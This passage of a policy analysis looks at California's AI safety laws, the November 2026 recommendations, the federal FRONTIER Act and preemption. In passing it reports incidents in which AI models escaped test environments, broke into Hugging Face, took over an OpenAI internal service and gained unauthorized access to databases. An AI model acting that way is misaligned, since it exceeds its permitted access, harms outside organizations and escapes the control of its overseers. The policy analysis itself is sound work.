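Newsom's experts then favored disclosure, but Bommasani and colleagues also wanted others to be able to verify what companies disclosed. Before passing SB 53, legislators removed the audits that would have provided some of this verification. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

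The November recommendations return to many of the ideas in SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Independent checks | Yearly audit | None required | Testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
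| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement | The same, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| AI that builds its successors | No specific limit | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | State can cap its development and use |

California had most of these ideas in 2024, two years before it recommended them, but apparently lacked the governor's support. The main addition is the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

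### What is law, and what is only proposed

Developers do not have to follow the November recommendations unless the legislature enacts them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The baseline standards would apply to all AI developers, a far larger group than the few companies that SB 53 covers. Legislators may well narrow that scope, as they narrowed SB 53.

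SB 813 is law but requires little of developers. The Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Under it, the state approves private "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. Moses explains that hiring one is voluntary. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can treat the assessment as relevant to liability, but not as conclusive. This gives careful developers a reason to hire one, but a developer that expects a poor result can decline.

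AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems to join a state registry from 2029 and meet standards for independence and reporting, but it doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor. The two laws are mostly groundwork for mandatory independent testing. If California introduces it, the state will need enough qualified testers and rules to stop developers from choosing lenient ones. Mandatory testing could begin before the registry does. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws.

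### What changed the state's position?

Three explanations are plausible: disclosures under SB 53, the publicity surrounding the Hugging Face break-in, and politics. They can all be partly right.

On the public record, disclosures are the weakest explanation. In announcing the recommendations, the Governor of California cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, along with growing concern about companies using AI to create new AI models. Hugging Face and OpenAI announced the best-known of these incidents themselves, so SB 53 did not bring it to light. A week before the recommendations, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also pointed to models that had gained unauthorized access to outside databases as a sign that once hypothetical risks were now real.

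SB 53 may have influenced the recommendations out of public view. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES while preparing them, and Cal OES receives developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries could describe how far companies have automated their own research, so they might have informed the proposed cap on recursive self-improvement. But the public had other reasons to worry about recursive self-improvement, so the proposal alone is weak evidence that the summaries influenced it.

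At the August hearing, legislators also heard that the most alarming AI incident so far fell below the act's own reporting threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins had warned in October 2025 that the high threshold might hamper governments' ability to address future harms. When a weak law's failure shows legislators what to fix, it can lead to a stronger law even if nobody learns anything from the documents it requires.

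The timing fits the break-in explanation well. OpenAI made its request a month after it announced that its models were responsible, and Newsom issued his order four weeks after that. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to alarm over incidents of this kind and notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The proposals for containment, shutdown and wider incident reporting also match what went wrong at OpenAI.

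But the break-in can't explain all of the demand for stronger rules, because some of it came earlier. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a state AI safety commission with power to regulate frontier companies. SB 813 was already before the legislature in June. The version published that month by CalMatters, a California news organization, gave the state until January 2028 for its work on selecting and regulating verification organizations. Moses gives May 1, 2027, as the deadline for the selection criteria. If these deadlines concern the same work, the break-in may have sped up a policy that legislators already wanted.

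**Politics.** Newsom released the recommendations in Washington with about seven weeks left in office, and used the occasion to accuse President Trump of leaving AI regulation to the companies. If he wanted to contrast himself with Trump, he had a reason to propose strict rules, and he would not have to carry them out. Politics may explain the setting and tone of the announcement better than the content of the recommendations. This explanation overlaps with the second, since a widely reported break-in makes strict rules more popular.

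Dated records could help separate the explanations. If agency staff were drafting mandatory standards before July 21, the break-in did not prompt that work. If the recommendations relied on details that appeared only in the confidential summaries, disclosure deserves some credit. If legislators pass strict rules in 2027, after Newsom has left office and public attention has faded, his personal ambitions can't be the whole explanation. Outsiders will struggle to check whether the recommendations relied on the summaries, because the California Legislature exempted the summaries and incident reports from public-records requests. Cal OES could state publicly whether anyone used the summaries to prepare the recommendations, without revealing their contents.

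### OpenAI's new position

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it became the first major developer to ask for a stronger version. According to Constantin, the company wants the act to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

The company defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not the July 5 takeover of OpenAI's own internal service, which was the best opportunity for an early warning. It might also exclude the hijacking of a public website if no confidential information was at risk.

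OpenAI's request is evidence that an accident can change a company's position on a law, but not that OpenAI now favors strict regulation in general. State officials were pressuring OpenAI, and a company under pressure benefits from proposing the reform itself. The request may still matter, because legislators who want to extend SB 53 to models in training can now cite a request from the developer that the change would most obviously have affected.

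### Other legislatures copied the law before there was much evidence

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. But New York's legislature had passed its own bill before Newsom signed SB 53, so California influenced the final version and not the original idea. Both states borrowed California's wording before developers' disclosures could have shown much about how well it worked. New York settled its final text less than three months after SB 53 took effect, and Illinois enacted its law about six months after.

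Borrowing from California's SB 53 made New York's law weaker in one respect. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that New York's original bill set a much lower threshold for reporting incidents than California's law. The final version uses California's definition, though with a shorter deadline. New York's governor might have insisted on a narrower definition even if SB 53 had not provided one.

Illinois treated California's model as a minimum and added the independent audits that California had dropped, whereas New York used the model as a reason to accept weaker requirements. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, before the break-in, so the legislature didn't need a famous incident to persuade it to require audits.

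Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on July 23 with four cosponsors. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) follows SB 53 closely on safety frameworks, transparency reports and catastrophic risk, but it would require reports of any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The printed text is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, so the sponsors very likely chose the broader reporting requirement without knowing about OpenAI's role.

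The bill would also require much more outside checking than SB 53. To fall into either of its upper tiers, a company must exceed one threshold for revenue and another for spending on AI. The revenue threshold starts at $50 million over three years, against SB 53's $500 million in one year, so the bill could reach some companies that SB 53 leaves out. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the two upper tiers, both measured over the previous three years:

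| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of whether it follows its framework | The same, plus continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

A federal official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the Secretary of Commerce could temporarily stop the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The usual penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day. The daily rate makes clear how to count a continuing violation, which SB 53 leaves open.

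The standard for adequate safeguards requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is weaker than it may sound. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion a year in benefits but had a 5 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage would be 0.05 × $1 trillion = $50 billion a year, so on a simple calculation the model would pass, even though many people would consider it far too dangerous to release.

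The House sent the bill to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September.

### Can a weak law get in the way of a strong one?

Supporters of disclosure laws see them as a first step, but a weak law can take the place of a strong one. Politicians can claim to have dealt with the problem, companies can argue that the existing rules need more time, and the public may lose interest. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, now thinks Newsom should have signed the first one.

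Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much the weak law achieves by itself. Suppose a strong law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 50 percent and a weak one by 10 percent, and that without the weak law, the strong one has a 40 percent chance of passing. Skipping the weak law then gives an expected reduction of 0.4 × 50 = 20 percent. Passing it gives 10 percent for certain, plus another 40 points if the strong law follows. The two choices are equally good if the strong law still has a 25 percent chance, since

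10 + 0.25 × 40 = 20.

In this invented example, the weak law can make the strong one considerably less likely and still be worth passing. But if the weak law cuts risk by only 2 percent, it does more harm than good once the strong law's chance of passing falls below 37.5 percent. The less a disclosure law achieves, the smaller the drop in the strong law's chance that would outweigh its benefit.

California's experience doesn't support the strongest version of the objection. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before SB 53 existed, so SB 53 could not have displaced it. SB 53 also didn't stop the state from proposing much stricter rules a little over a year after it passed. It is harder to know what would have happened after the break-in if California had had no AI safety law. Legislators might have started with a stricter bill, or they might have spent the autumn arguing about definitions that SB 53 settled.

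### A federal law could become a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act illustrates the more serious form of the objection, that a national law based on early state laws can prevent states from improving on them. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The clause may also override existing laws, despite the word "new", since Trahan's office names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

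Under the bill, California probably could not enact its proposals for independent testing and wider incident reporting. The effect on its shutdown power and its cap on recursive self-improvement is less clear, because neither clearly falls under any of the three subjects. The bill preserves state laws that apply generally, so it should still allow lawsuits like California's case against OpenAI, which rests on consumer-protection and nuisance law. State attorneys general could also choose to help enforce the federal rules.

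Such a law could still allow learning from evidence, since the federal official would review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year. But the official could only raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, some dangerous models could therefore fall outside the federal rules. States might be unable to cover them, leaving only Congress able to close the gap.

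Other federal proposals combine new safety duties with limits on state law. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have restricted state rules for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The summary of their July bill gives no end date for its limits on state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

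According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by late October. The White House wants states to stop regulating AI, but a president can't cancel a state law by executive order alone. The administration can also ask courts to block state laws, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws among others. SB 53 remains in force for now. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's approach or treat it as a minimum that states could exceed.

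### Free speech and compelled disclosure

Courts could also limit disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people and companies speak. The government has considerable freedom to require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but less freedom to make them express opinions on disputed subjects.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California suggest which disclosures a state can require. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly makes it give opinions about catastrophic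 risk. California could answer that weapons and cyberattacks are physical dangers, unlike lawful speech on social media, and that the act lets developers describe their practices in their own words.

SB 53 does not appear to have faced a challenge of this kind, though xAI makes related arguments in its lawsuit over a different California law, which requires summaries of training data. A successful challenge to SB 53 would be more likely to strike down the parts that require explanations than those that require a release date or the time of an incident. Legislators would still get some facts but lose developers' reasons for thinking their models safe, which they need to write better standards.

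A direct safety standard could be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a disclosure law, because a rule requiring a company to test a model before release mainly regulates what the company does. Developers might still argue that limits on a model restrict speech, and if a court agreed, safety standards would be at risk too.
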